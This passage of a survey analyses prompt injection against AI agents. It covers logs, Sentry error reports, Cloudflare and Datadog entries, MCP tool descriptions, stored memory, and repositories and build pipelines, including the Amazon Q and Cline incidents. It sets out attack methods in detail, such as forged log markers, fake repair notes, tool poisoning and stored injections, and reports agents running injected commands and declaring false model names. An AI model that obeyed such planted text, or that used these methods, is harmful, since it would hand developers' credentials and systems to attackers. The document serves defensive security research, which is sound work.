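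Tracebit built an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths, and gave agents on five leading models a low-privileged login. Over 152 runs, agents gained full administrator access 57% of the time in the ordinary account and 5% of the time in the account with the planted text. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 93% to 0%. Agents still completed at least one attack path in 15% of runs with the planted text, compared with 91% without it, but they also set off the decoy's alarm every time they did so.

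The ordinary account contained no decoy, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the decoy. The drop is probably too large to have been caused by a harmless decoy alone, but a third set of runs with such a decoy would have settled it. Tracebit sells decoys and now offers this feature to customers.

Which subject works best also depends on the model. Dangerous biology stopped the Western models, while Chinese models from Chinese providers reacted more to politically sensitive topics. Schneier (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that the method only works on agents with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run models without guardrails on their own machines. Tracebit has not yet tested such models.

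### From injected orders to bait

*Say Shibboleth* directly tests whether Palisade's kind of message still works. The researchers set up a fake MCP server and tried to learn which model was attacking it. In one version, the server required the model's name before opening a session. In two others, it included an injected request for the name, written in the AgentDojo style that had worked best on GPT-4o. Five models attacked each version three times.

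Agents gave the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs with the requirement and in none of the 30 runs with the injection. They replied to the address in the injected message 27 times, but sent only empty replies, placeholders or a false name that the message had suggested. An injection can therefore reveal that a language model is present even when it does not reveal which one, because an ordinary scanning script would be unlikely to respond.

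The injection also exposes the decoy. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent had seen a giveaway name on the lab's network. In all 21 remaining injection runs, the agent identified the message as a prompt injection during the attack, and in 12 it went on to call the machine a honeypot or trap because of the message. One agent warned in its report that the server was collecting information about AI agents. This agrees with the Honeyval results on decoys that attempted injections. The test used a published wording that developers may have trained their models to resist. A new wording might work better, but a defender would have to keep replacing it.

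Bait seems to hold up better. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* describes 15 defenses against attacking agents, most of which don't use prompt injection, and reports that the defenses protected all 11 practice machines in its tests. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) showed 21 models 174 snapshots of systems, such as file listings and server responses, and asked which lines they would attack. The models took the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers in an earlier study. When a model identified something as a trap in its reasoning, it still chose to attack it 73% of the time.

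In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) notes that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. Marking a suspicious line carried no risk, whereas an agent in a real attack risks discovery. The result also conflicts with an earlier Tracebit study, in which telling agents that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. Even if the bait works as well as the snapshots suggest, it may only raise an alarm. Decoys made the human testers less likely to target real weaknesses, but had no clear effect on whether the models did so.

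### Shibboleth

*Say Shibboleth* introduces Shibboleth, a system in which the defender offers something an attacker wants, such as login keys, and requires the agent to do something revealing to get it. The name comes from a biblical story in which the pronunciation of one word revealed where a speaker came from. The researchers concede that the boundary with prompt injection is fuzzy. By the definition used here, most of these requirements are not prompt injection, because a server's owner has the authority to decide what visitors must provide, even if the reason given is false.

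On the fake MCP server, the agent must first name its model. Agents often give false names, usually those of retired models, so the server rejects common borrowed names and placeholders with an error. The researchers then take the first valid name as the answer. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs across three traps, compared with 76% for accepting the first name an agent sent.

The agent must then write several short texts, such as an entry in an operator's log and a plan for undoing a change. Models have recognizable writing habits, and the classifier measures them by counting sequences of two to five characters, with less weight on common ones. Each text becomes a list of numbers, and the average over an agent's texts is its fingerprint, f. The classifier picks the model m with the highest value of

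cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

Here T_m is the average fingerprint from known runs of model m, and μ is the average over all known runs. Subtracting μ removes what the models have in common, and the cosine measures how similar the remaining patterns are. The defender can add a new model by recording a few of its attacks.

With 15 candidate models, the combined method identified the correct model in 90% to 92% of runs on the two traps that collect both names and writing. It did about as well when the attacking harness or the type of task was absent from the training data. Most of this accuracy comes from the names the agents declare. Writing alone identified the model in 36% to 54% of runs, well above the 7% expected from guessing but too low to rely on.

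The harness has little influence on what the model writes, so identifying it requires different evidence. A separate trap leaks three credentials in different formats. Some harnesses shorten certain kinds of secret before the model sees them, so which credential the agent later uses, and whether it arrives complete, helps narrow down the harness. The trap also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds, because some harnesses end a slow command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model continue. Finally, the trap records whether several requests arrive together or one after another.

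These rules identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. Claude Code was the easiest to identify, at 96%, but it ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test can't fully separate the harness's behavior from the model's.

Timing thus gives more information here than in Palisade's honeypot, where it only separated machines from people. The Shibboleth logs also suggest that a fixed limit of 1.7 seconds no longer works. In one log, the model Kimi-K3 took about 3 to 9 seconds to submit each text, which Palisade's test would have counted as too slow for an agent. A person would have needed longer to write the same paragraphs, so response time is still useful evidence if the limit depends on how much the visitor has to write.

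An attacker who knows about Shibboleth can tell the agent to give a particular false model name. Six models given this instruction complied in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the combined method fell to 8%, because it accepts any valid declaration. Identification from writing alone was still correct in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction. Accepting a declared name only when the database contains that model's writing raised the combined accuracy to 79%. But all the false names in the test belonged to models outside the database. The check would not stop an attacker who used the name of a model in the database.

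A small deployment of the trap on the internet has already recorded real attacks, including one that the trap attributed to DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness. The researchers had tested neither the model nor the harness, so the attribution is presumably based on how the agent identified itself.

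## Logs, error reports and other text returned by tools

A hostile server can inject text only into agents that connect to it. Agents that repair software or monitor networks read text from many more people, because logs and error reports include text sent by strangers.

### From a bad request to an agent's context

The usual route has four steps:

1. An outsider sends a request that an application cannot process, such as a form with a malformed value.
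2. The application writes an error to its log, together with the input that caused it, because a programmer will want to see that input.
3. Someone on the application's own team asks an agent to find out what is going wrong.
4. The agent fetches the recent errors, and the outsider's words enter its context, where they can affect its next command.

The outsider needs no account on the agent's system or on the cloud service that stores the logs. Shah points out that any ordinary user whose input triggers an error can add text to the log. Adding text to a security log requires even less access, because the log records the username even when a login fails. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the fields that a visitor fills in, including the web address requested, the name the browser reports for itself, and the username in an attempted login. A single request can also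 contain both an attempted break-in and a note calling it harmless.

This is usually blind injection, since the outsider doesn't see what the agent does with the text, but sending it takes almost no effort. Text in code repositories reaches coding agents in much the same way.

Tenable, a security company, demonstrated prompt injection through logs on Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for managing cloud systems. Its researchers put an instruction in the browser-name field of a web request, and a user then asked the assistant to summarize the resulting log entry. SecurityWeek reports that Google has patched the weakness.

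An outsider can also mislead an agent without giving it orders. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes a study in which researchers used crafted requests to plant misleading telemetry, the records that running software produces about itself. Agents that managed IT systems read this telemetry and compromised their own server clusters. Planted text that only states something false falls outside the definition of prompt injection, though it can cause the same damage.

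### Models that only read the logs

A model that reads logs can do harm even if it has no tools. Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini as a security analyst's assistant that classifies log entries, summarizes them or recommends a response. For each task, they generated 200 artificial entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, and injected text into one field of every attack entry. They counted an injection as successful if the model classified the attack as harmless, left it out of the summary or recommended doing nothing.

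Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. Text claiming to come from the security team did so 68% of the time with the simplest prompt. The most effective technique, a forged end-of-log marker followed by a verdict, corrupted 96% of the summaries. The model mostly left the attack out or described it mildly and seldom called these entries harmless outright, so software that checks only for an explicit "benign" label would miss nearly all of these cases.

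The researchers report no run without injected text, which would show how often the model misses attacks when there is no injection. One of their techniques, disguising the injected text as encoded data, provides a fairly good substitute. It had no effect on any task, which means the model almost never missed an attack when it ignored the injection.

GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and the entries came from templates, not real traffic. The ranking of techniques probably carries over to other models better than the success rates do. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator from earlier published results. It predicted a 92% success rate for plain orders, but the rate with the real model was 0%.

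### LogJack

Shah's LogJack benchmark tests agents that can act on what they read. It consists of 42 texts stored as real resources in Amazon's cloud: application logs, error reports, build output, records of account activity and logs from small cloud programs. Ten are harmless controls. Each of the other 32 contains an injected command that would, for example, grant extra permissions, leak data or change a setting. Six of these commands would run an outsider's code on the machine.

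Some of the injected texts openly claim to override the system. Others look like ordinary repair notes and cite a company procedure that does not exist. A third group splits the command over several lines or hides it in structured data.

The agent had three tools for reading and two for running cloud and shell commands. The harness intercepted every command before it ran, so the researcher's demonstration caused no real damage. Shah tested eight models under three prompts. The "active" prompt allowed the agent to run commands to investigate and fix problems, the "passive" prompt added that it must not carry out any fix, and the "encouraged" prompt told it to apply fixes directly. Shah gave each model each text five times per prompt, which gives 160 trials with injected commands.

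Shah counted a hijack only when the agent's first dangerous command matched the injected command word for word. The table also shows how often an agent issued any dangerous command.

| Model | Hijacked, active prompt | Any dangerous command, active prompt | Any dangerous command, harmless controls, active prompt | Hijacked, passive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
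| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these numbers look different when compared with the controls, several of which are reports of resolved incidents that still contain the repair commands. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of control trials, so part of its 86.2% reflects a tendency to run whatever commands a log contains, whether or not an attacker wrote them. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on the controls as on the attacks, which suggests that the injections added little beyond the 8.8% of exact hijacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran an injected command, but it issued other dangerous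 commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the control trials. Shah attributes this to the injected text influencing the repairs the model came up with itself. Shah admits that the patterns used to classify commands as dangerous are crude, so small differences in these columns mean little.

Recognizing an injection did not reliably prevent harm. Sonnet flagged the text as suspicious in 115 of 160 trials and Opus in 128. Gemini once spotted a suspicious address in an injected command, removed the address, and issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting on a live system.

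Disguising the injected text mattered as much as it did for Pandey and Bhujang. GPT-4o did not follow one openly hostile text in any of five trials, but followed one that cited a fake procedure in all five. Devstral's output justified a command on the grounds that the logs documented the resolution. A debugging agent is supposed to find and use repair notes, so a convincing fake note is hard to reject on style alone. Three filters that Shah ran on the tool outputs caught at most one of the 32 texts, although they recognized the same texts without the log around them.

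The passive prompt nearly eliminated hijacking for every model except Llama, but it also left the agent unable to repair anything. Permission to fix things was apparently enough for hijacking to succeed, since pushing agents to apply fixes made little difference overall. For the six texts that would run an outsider's code, Shah's counts summed over all models are 108 successes in 240 trials under the active prompt, 114 under the encouraged one and 8 under the passive one.

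Shah ran the tests in April 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. The 32 texts were also fixed in advance, so a low rate shows resistance only to those texts, not to an attacker who keeps rewording.

### False error reports in Sentry

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. A website that uses it includes a key, called a Data Source Name (DSN), in the code that visitors' browsers download, so that the browsers can report crashes. The key lets its holder send reports but not read them, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. Anyone who copies the key can therefore report a crash that never happened.

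Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents that the company calls "agentjacking". Many developers connect their agent to Sentry through MCP, the standard for linking agents to outside tools, and then ask it to fix the open errors. Sentry's MCP server returns the error reports, including any false ones. Tenet's false report contained a command presented as Sentry's advice for resolving the error. The agent ran the command on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges, downloading and starting a software package that Tenet controlled. A real attacker could have used that package to collect cloud keys and other login secrets.

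Muncaster (2026) explains in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that formatting marks in the false report had turned into a layout identical to Sentry's template by the time the agent received it. The agent therefore got one document in which Sentry's words and the stranger's looked alike.

The attack needed one agent with access to both Sentry's MCP server and a shell. The server returns text and does not run the commands in it, so an agent without a shell could at worst have repeated the bad advice to the developer, who might have noticed that something was wrong. A shell is riskier in general, but an agent that reads only the developer's own words would not receive a stranger's command to run. A security team that reviewed each tool separately could therefore have approved both without making a mistake in either review.

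Tenet found 2,388 organizations with valid keys that would accept false reports. Sentry makes these keys public on purpose, so a large number is expected. An organization is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads Sentry's reports and can run commands without someone stopping it. The count does not measure how many organizations have such an agent, or how many agents have been hijacked.

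The success rate was 85% among agents that received the false report, including Claude Code, Cursor (a popular coding tool with a built-in agent) and Codex, so it can't be applied to the 2,388 organizations. Tenet also saw more than 100 agents act on the injected errors. It describes this as controlled testing but adds that agents ran its code at organizations ranging from independent developers to Fortune 500 companies. Muncaster writes of more than 100 "real-world targets". CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* goes further and says the tests compromised several Fortune 500 companies. The study is best classed as a researchers' demonstration that reached agents outside the laboratory.

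The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026, six days before publishing. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It instead added a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's reports. An attacker can get past the filter by wording the report differently.

Sentry's position on the cause is reasonable, because its service has to accept reports from the browsers of unknown people and can't tell an invented crash from a real one. It could still make fake reports less convincing, for instance by stripping the formatting from outside text so that a stranger couldn't imitate Sentry's layout. LogJack suggests this would have limited benefit, because several of the models tested followed commands in plain, unformatted log lines.

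The claim in Tenet's title that "nothing catches" the attack is too strong. Tenet argues that firewalls and similar products have nothing to block because every step uses access that someone has legitimately granted. But a harness that asks for approval before it runs a command gives the developer a chance to refuse, and one that blocks downloads would have stopped Tenet's package. Tenet, which sells protection for agents, later released a free tool that asks for approval and blocks downloads.

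The agents also ran the command when prompted to ignore untrusted data. LogJack's passive prompt worked much better on most models, probably because an agent can follow its ban on all fixes without judging which text to trust. To ignore untrusted data, an agent has to work out which data that is, and Tenet had designed the report to make this hard.

### Blocked requests and a second agent

Tenet extended the work in August 2026 with a talk at the security conference DEF CON. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes three demonstrations, one of which used Cloudflare. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, blocks suspicious requests before they arrive, and logs what it blocks. Tenet sent a request that was bound to be blocked, with text in the browser-name field that resembled the output of a security scanner. Cloudflare's firewall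 blocked the request, but the log entry contained the injected text. When a user asked an agent to review the event, the agent tried to fix the supposed problem by changing the domain's DNS records, which determine where its web and email traffic goes. The change sent that traffic to the attacker's domain.

The agent in this demonstration could read the logs and change the DNS records. Tenet found at least 48 organizations with a setup that might be susceptible, including six in the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by claiming that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. That is about the share of those companies that use Cloudflare, and most of them may have no such agent.

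The Cloudflare attack worked in 90% of attempts on Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that never ran an injected command in LogJack. LogJack counts only exact copies of a shell or cloud command, and Tenet's agent had a different harness and task, but the wording of the attack may be the main reason for the difference. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that Tenet had a second AI session work on the attack, using clues in the target's refusals to find wording it would accept. If that process produced the text in the Cloudflare test, the gap between 0% and 90% shows that testing a model on a fixed set of texts reveals little about how often an attacker who can practice on that model would succeed.

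The second demonstration used Datadog, a monitoring service, and closely resembles the first Sentry study. Websites had exposed more than 2,700 keys that let strangers submit log entries. A false alert led Claude Code to run a command and send out cloud credentials.

The third again used Sentry but added another agent, Sentry's own Seer, which analyzes errors. Seer read the false report and included the attacker's fix in its analysis, and a coding agent such as Cursor then received the fix as Seer's conclusion. In the notation used earlier, the attacker's text entered Seer's C, and Seer's output became part of the coding agent's C. A rule telling the coding agent to distrust raw error reports would not have applied, because the coding agent never needed to see the raw report.

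Tenet says it reported everything to the three companies before the talk and that whatever could be fixed had been fixed. It also says the platforms accept that they cannot close the gap on their side. All three attacks were demonstrations by researchers.

### Instructions in a tool's description

An agent also reads text about its tools before it uses any of them. When a user connects an MCP server, the server supplies a description of each tool, and the harness puts these descriptions into the context. In Bolin's account of Codex, the tool definitions come before the user's request. Malicious text in a description is therefore in the context from the first step, even if the agent never calls the tool.

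Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this "tool poisoning" and demonstrated it on Cursor. In the first demonstration, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained instructions for the agent to read private files, including a login key, and pass their contents as an extra argument. The agent followed them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not display the full argument, so the user could approve the addition without noticing the key.

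In the second demonstration, the user had connected two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one with the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. It didn't need to call the adding tool, so a record of tool calls would show only the trusted server.

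A server can also change its descriptions after the user has approved them, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". Software can detect this by storing a fingerprint of each approved description and checking later versions against it, but this does not catch a description that was malicious from the start.

Attacking through a tool description is harder than attacking through a log, because the attacker must persuade someone to connect a server or gain control of one that is already connected. It also falls outside the attacker model of Ying and colleagues, in which the attacker can add text to an input but cannot change the tools. But a tool description gives the attacker a better position, because the model is meant to follow the instructions in it. Developers could in principle train a model never to take orders from a log, which is only data. The author of a tool description, however,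 has the authority to explain how the tool works. That authority doesn't extend to the user's private files or to another company's email tool, and the model may have to separate legitimate instructions from illegitimate ones within a single paragraph.

Both of Invariant Labs' cases are demonstrations by researchers, and the notice gives no success rates. It names Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier among the providers at risk, but the two experiments cover only Cursor. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* cites a January 2026 paper that reported success rates of up to 84.2% across 12 agents.

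### Instructions that act in a later session

The attacks described so far take effect during the task in which the agent reads the text. Many agents now keep notes between sessions in memory, files or the applications they use. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies injections that get into this stored material and act later. It compares them to stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves an attacker's code and delivers it to later visitors.

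An attack of this kind goes through four stages. The text reaches the agent, the agent saves it or something derived from it, a later session brings it back into the context, and the model acts on it. Let N be the number of attempts, N_W the number in which the agent saved the material, N_I the number in which it also returned to the context, and N_A the number in which the attacker's aim was then achieved. The overall success rate is

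N_A / N = (N_W / N) × (N_I / N_W) × (N_A / N_I)

A defense that makes any one of the three factors zero stops the attack.

Xie and colleagues built 486 test cases in online shopping, travel and finance for an agent with a memory, a file system and 14 tools. In each case the agent first received a hostile request. They then ended the session, deleted the conversation but kept the stored material, and opened a new session with an innocent request. They tested five models and ran every case three times in a sandbox, so these results too come from a researchers' demonstration.

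On average, the agents saved the material in 77.4% of attempts. It returned to the context in 86.3% of those cases, and the model acted on it in 64.6% of the cases where it returned. The overall success rate was 41.9%. (Multiplying the three averages gives about 43%, because the researchers averaged each rate separately over models and settings.)

In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar overall rates, 34.6% and 28.4%, but different weaknesses. GLM-5.1 saved the hostile material only 37% of the time but acted on it whenever it came back. The Llama model was weaker at the saving stage. It saved the material 96.3% of the time and acted on it in 39.6% of the cases where it came back. That lower rate may not show resistance to the attack, since a small model may simply fail to use what it has stored. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which saved nearly everything, had the highest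 overall rate in all three settings, at 53% to 74%.

How often stored text returns to the agent's context depends on where the agent stores it. Text in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session returned every time, while text that the agent had to search for returned only about half the time, mostly because the agent didn't search. The standing instructions that Codex adds to each new context are an example of text that loads automatically, and an outsider who could get a sentence into such a file would not need to wait for a suitable search.

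Success also depended on the attacker's aim. Planting a false fact worked in 73.6% of attempts and changing the agent's actions in 35.5%, but changing the criteria it used to choose between options worked in only 6.8%. The false facts raise the same problem of definition as misleading telemetry. The attacker gives an instruction in the first session, when the agent saves the fact, but in the second session the agent is misinformed rather than following an instruction. This may give the model little reason for suspicion and explain why the attack works so well.

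These rates don't apply directly to logs, because the tests began with a request from the attacker (direct injection). The results are more relevant to an agent that several people share than to one that reads a stranger's error message. A log entry would have the same effect only if the agent obeyed it and saved something, and agents may well refuse to do that more often than they refuse a user's request. Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers could use Tenet's log injections to leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools, but gives no rate.

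Stored injections would also be harder to investigate. The agent may save a summary instead of the original words, so an engineer who looks into a strange action weeks later might find an ordinary-looking note with no sign of who prompted it. Deleting the original log entry would not remove the note.

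## Repositories, issues and build pipelines

Coding agents do most of their work in repositories, the folders in which the version-control program Git keeps a project's files and their history. On GitHub and similar hosting sites, anyone can report a problem to a public project by opening an issue, or propose a change in a pull request, which the project's maintainers may merge into the code. An agent that fixes bugs or reviews changes has to read these issues and pull requests, whoever wrote them.

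### What a coding agent reads and what it holds

| Text | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Issue titles, issue descriptions and comments | On a public project, usually anyone with an account |
| Pull request titles, descriptions and proposed code | The same people; on a private project, anyone with access to it |
| READMEs, configuration files and standing instructions for agents | People with write access, and outsiders whose changes a maintainer has merged |
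| Package instructions, vendor documentation and error messages | Whoever publishes the package |

When a developer downloads a stranger's repository, the stranger controls all of its files.

Some configuration files can do harm without influencing the model because they name programs for other software to run. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight such flaws, which let a repository's Git settings run commands through seven coding agents. Four were still unpatched at publication.

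Package instructions work because the model trusts them. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) describes researchers who traced what had started each installation of unknown or untrusted code and found that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved. One of the researchers, Alon Hertz, says agents treat vendors' documentation as "ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

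An agent on a developer's machine normally has the developer's privileges, which can include cloud keys, login keys and access to private projects. Because the developer starts each task, an attacker has to wait until the developer opens the repository or asks for a review. The developer may also have to approve commands.

A build pipeline is a series of jobs that automatically test, package or publish software when something happens in a repository. Each job runs on a machine called a runner. According to Microsoft, a runner on GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, may hold a token for the repository (a string that works like a password for a program), cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for other companies' services. Some pipelines now start an agent whenever anyone opens an issue. An attacker can then choose when the agent runs, and often nobody is there to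 approve its commands.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), available as an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. In a real attack in July 2025, an outsider got a hostile prompt into an official release of the extension. The attacker did not gain access by manipulating a model.

The attacker got in through the pipeline that built the extension. In *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild*, AWS (2025) explains that its build service could automatically build an outsider's pull request, and so run the outsider's code. That code could search the build machine's memory for the token that gave the service access to the repository. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had inappropriate permissions that let the attacker add code to the repository, and the next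 release automatically included that code.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates the later steps from public GitHub records. On 13 July the attacker added a file containing the prompt and changed the packaging script so that only release builds would fetch it, which kept it out of tests. Version 1.84.0 was released with the change on 17 July. The new code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with every tool approved in advance and without asking the user anything. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes the prompt as a request for commands that would wipe the computer and the user's cloud resources.

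AWS inspected the release and found that a syntax error had prevented the code from running, so no agent received the prompt. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations, but this figure covers the extension's whole time in the store, not just version 1.84.0. The hacker told 404 Media, which broke the story in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that much worse damage had been possible.

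If the code had run, it would have passed the prompt to the agent as its input, which makes this direct injection by a program instead of a person. This is an odd way to use the access, because someone who can put code into an extension can have that code delete files itself, without depending on a model that might refuse. One possible advantage of using a prompt is that a scanner looking for destructive code may miss a paragraph of English.

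AWS replaced the token, removed the code and withdrew version 1.84.0. According to Zenity Labs' timeline, AWS released the clean version 1.85.0 on 19 July, four days before its public notice. AWS also made it harder for a build to read the machine's memory. It still advises customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically, because code in a build can access anything the build environment can.

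The hacker mentioned a late-June pull request, but Zenity Labs found no activity in the repository that month by the account that later added the prompt. A different account may have submitted it. Wiz's *CodeBreach* and AWS both identify a pull request as the way in.

### Cline, February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a flaw in a separate agent that Cline's maintainers used to run the project. On 21 December 2025, they set up Claude to triage GitHub issues by reading each new one and giving a first response.

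Anyone with a GitHub account could start the triage agent by opening an issue. The agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. The pipeline pasted the issue's title into the prompt, so a stranger's words became part of the request (U in the earlier notation), without the markers that would set off tool output. It still makes sense to call this indirect injection, because the agent was working for Cline and the title was part of the material it had to examine.

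Khan tested the flaw on a copy of the repository. A title that presented installing a package as a necessary step was enough to make Claude Opus 4.5 install it in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. Installing the package ran a script that the model had no chance to inspect. The attack therefore depended on persuading the model to run one ordinary-looking command, after which conventional software could carry out the remaining steps.

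Willison points out that the triage job couldn't publish anything because it lacked the necessary secrets. But it shared a cache, a set of saved files that jobs reuse instead of downloading them again, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job, which held the publishing tokens, would run the attacker's code when it loaded them. Separating test releases from regular ones gave no protection either, because two of the three stores that carry Cline tie a token to the publisher rather than the product, and on the third, npm, both kinds of release used the same package.

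Khan reported all this privately on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach Cline, and published the account on 9 February. That day, Cline removed the triage agent, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache, and began replacing its tokens.

An attacker had apparently got in before the disclosure. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly releases failed in a way typical of Cacheract, Khan's public tool for tampering with caches. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the case, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test material and used the injection to steal the secrets. Khan is more cautious, calling the triage agent the most obvious way in but not a confirmed one. On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working credentials for two of the stores. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every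 old token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token and the exposed one still worked.

On 17 February an unknown person used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. A clean version replaced it about eight hours later, and Cline's code editor extensions were not affected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads in that time. A researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and its background service didn't start.

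The release of 17 February was an attack that was likely connected to Khan's demonstration, but the connection is unproven. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the actor "reportedly" exploited the injection. If the connection holds, a sentence in an issue title led to thousands of downloads that installed unauthorized software, and the impact was low because of the package the attacker chose.

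According to its security advisory, which Miggo reproduces, Cline later switched npm publishing to OIDC, which lets the pipeline prove its identity to npm without keeping a permanent password. That leaves no long-lived token to steal or forget. OIDC would not stop hostile code already running inside the publishing job, so removing the cache from that job also matters.

### Agents in other pipelines

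Other projects run agents in much the same way. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) reports that an outsider could open a single issue and run code through the default GitHub Actions set-ups that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish for their coding agents.

Microsoft has seen people try such injections in public repositories that use agents from several vendors. One person hid instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but the model still receives. Another opened an issue that looked like a request for diagnostic telemetry. The agent, which could search the repository, read files and open pull requests, followed the instructions and proposed a change that put hidden code on a documentation page. If a maintainer had merged the change, the page would have sent the attacker visitors' session tokens, which keep them logged in. The repository was a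 copy of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was practicing on it.

These attempts led Microsoft to examine Claude Code Action, the software that runs Claude Code in GitHub's pipelines and that Cline had used. The software could hide secrets from shell commands, but not from the agent's tool for reading files. In a laboratory demonstration, an injected request made the agent read the project's Anthropic key and reveal it in a form that GitHub's automatic filter for secrets didn't recognize. Removing an agent's shell may therefore not protect secrets if the agent can still read files and send text out. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and by 5 May Anthropic had blocked access to the files concerned.

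*Campaign Concluded*, an unsigned account of a campaign against build pipelines, names one project where Claude Code recognized the injected instructions and refused to follow them.

### A repository with nothing obviously wrong, June 2026

0DIN, Mozilla's program for finding security flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack on a developer's own machine. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked whether the owner of a public repository that contained no malicious code could take over the computers of people who opened it with Claude Code.

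The repository contained ordinary setup notes and a package that refused to work until the user had run an initialization command. The demonstration went like this:

1. A developer asks Claude Code to get the project running.
2. The agent installs the package, tries to use it and receives an error message that names the missing command.
3. The agent runs the command, as it would after any routine error.
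4. A setup script looks up a value in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, and runs whatever comes back.
5. The returned command gives the attacker a shell with the developer's privileges.

The attacker could now read every key in the developer's environment and leave a way back in. The developer saw two harmless lines of output. Because the final command was in a DNS record, the attacker could change it at any time without editing the repository.

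This attack depended very little on persuading the model. The false error reports in Sentry had to pass off a stranger's command as Sentry's advice, but here the project's author told people how to start the project, which an author is entitled to do. The instruction was deceptive only because of what the script did. Hall and Engelbrecht call the case indirect prompt injection, but a person who followed the same notes would also have lost control of the machine. Using an agent made the attack faster and made it less likely that anyone would read the script first.

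The final command was not in the repository, but the script that fetched a value and ran it was. Running downloaded text as a command is a well-known warning sign, so the claim that no scanner or reviewer would ever catch the attack goes too far. The agent could also have opened the script. Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate, so it is hard to say how often an agent would check first.

They report no fix from Anthropic. They recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including any script it calls and anything that script downloads. They also advise developers to treat setup instructions in an unfamiliar repository as untrusted code.

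### Azure DevOps, July 2026

Microsoft offers an MCP server that connects agents to Azure DevOps, its service for hosting code and running pipelines. The security company Manifold Security published a report on this server on 21 July 2026, according to *Invisible Ink* (2026). *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes the finding and its demonstration.

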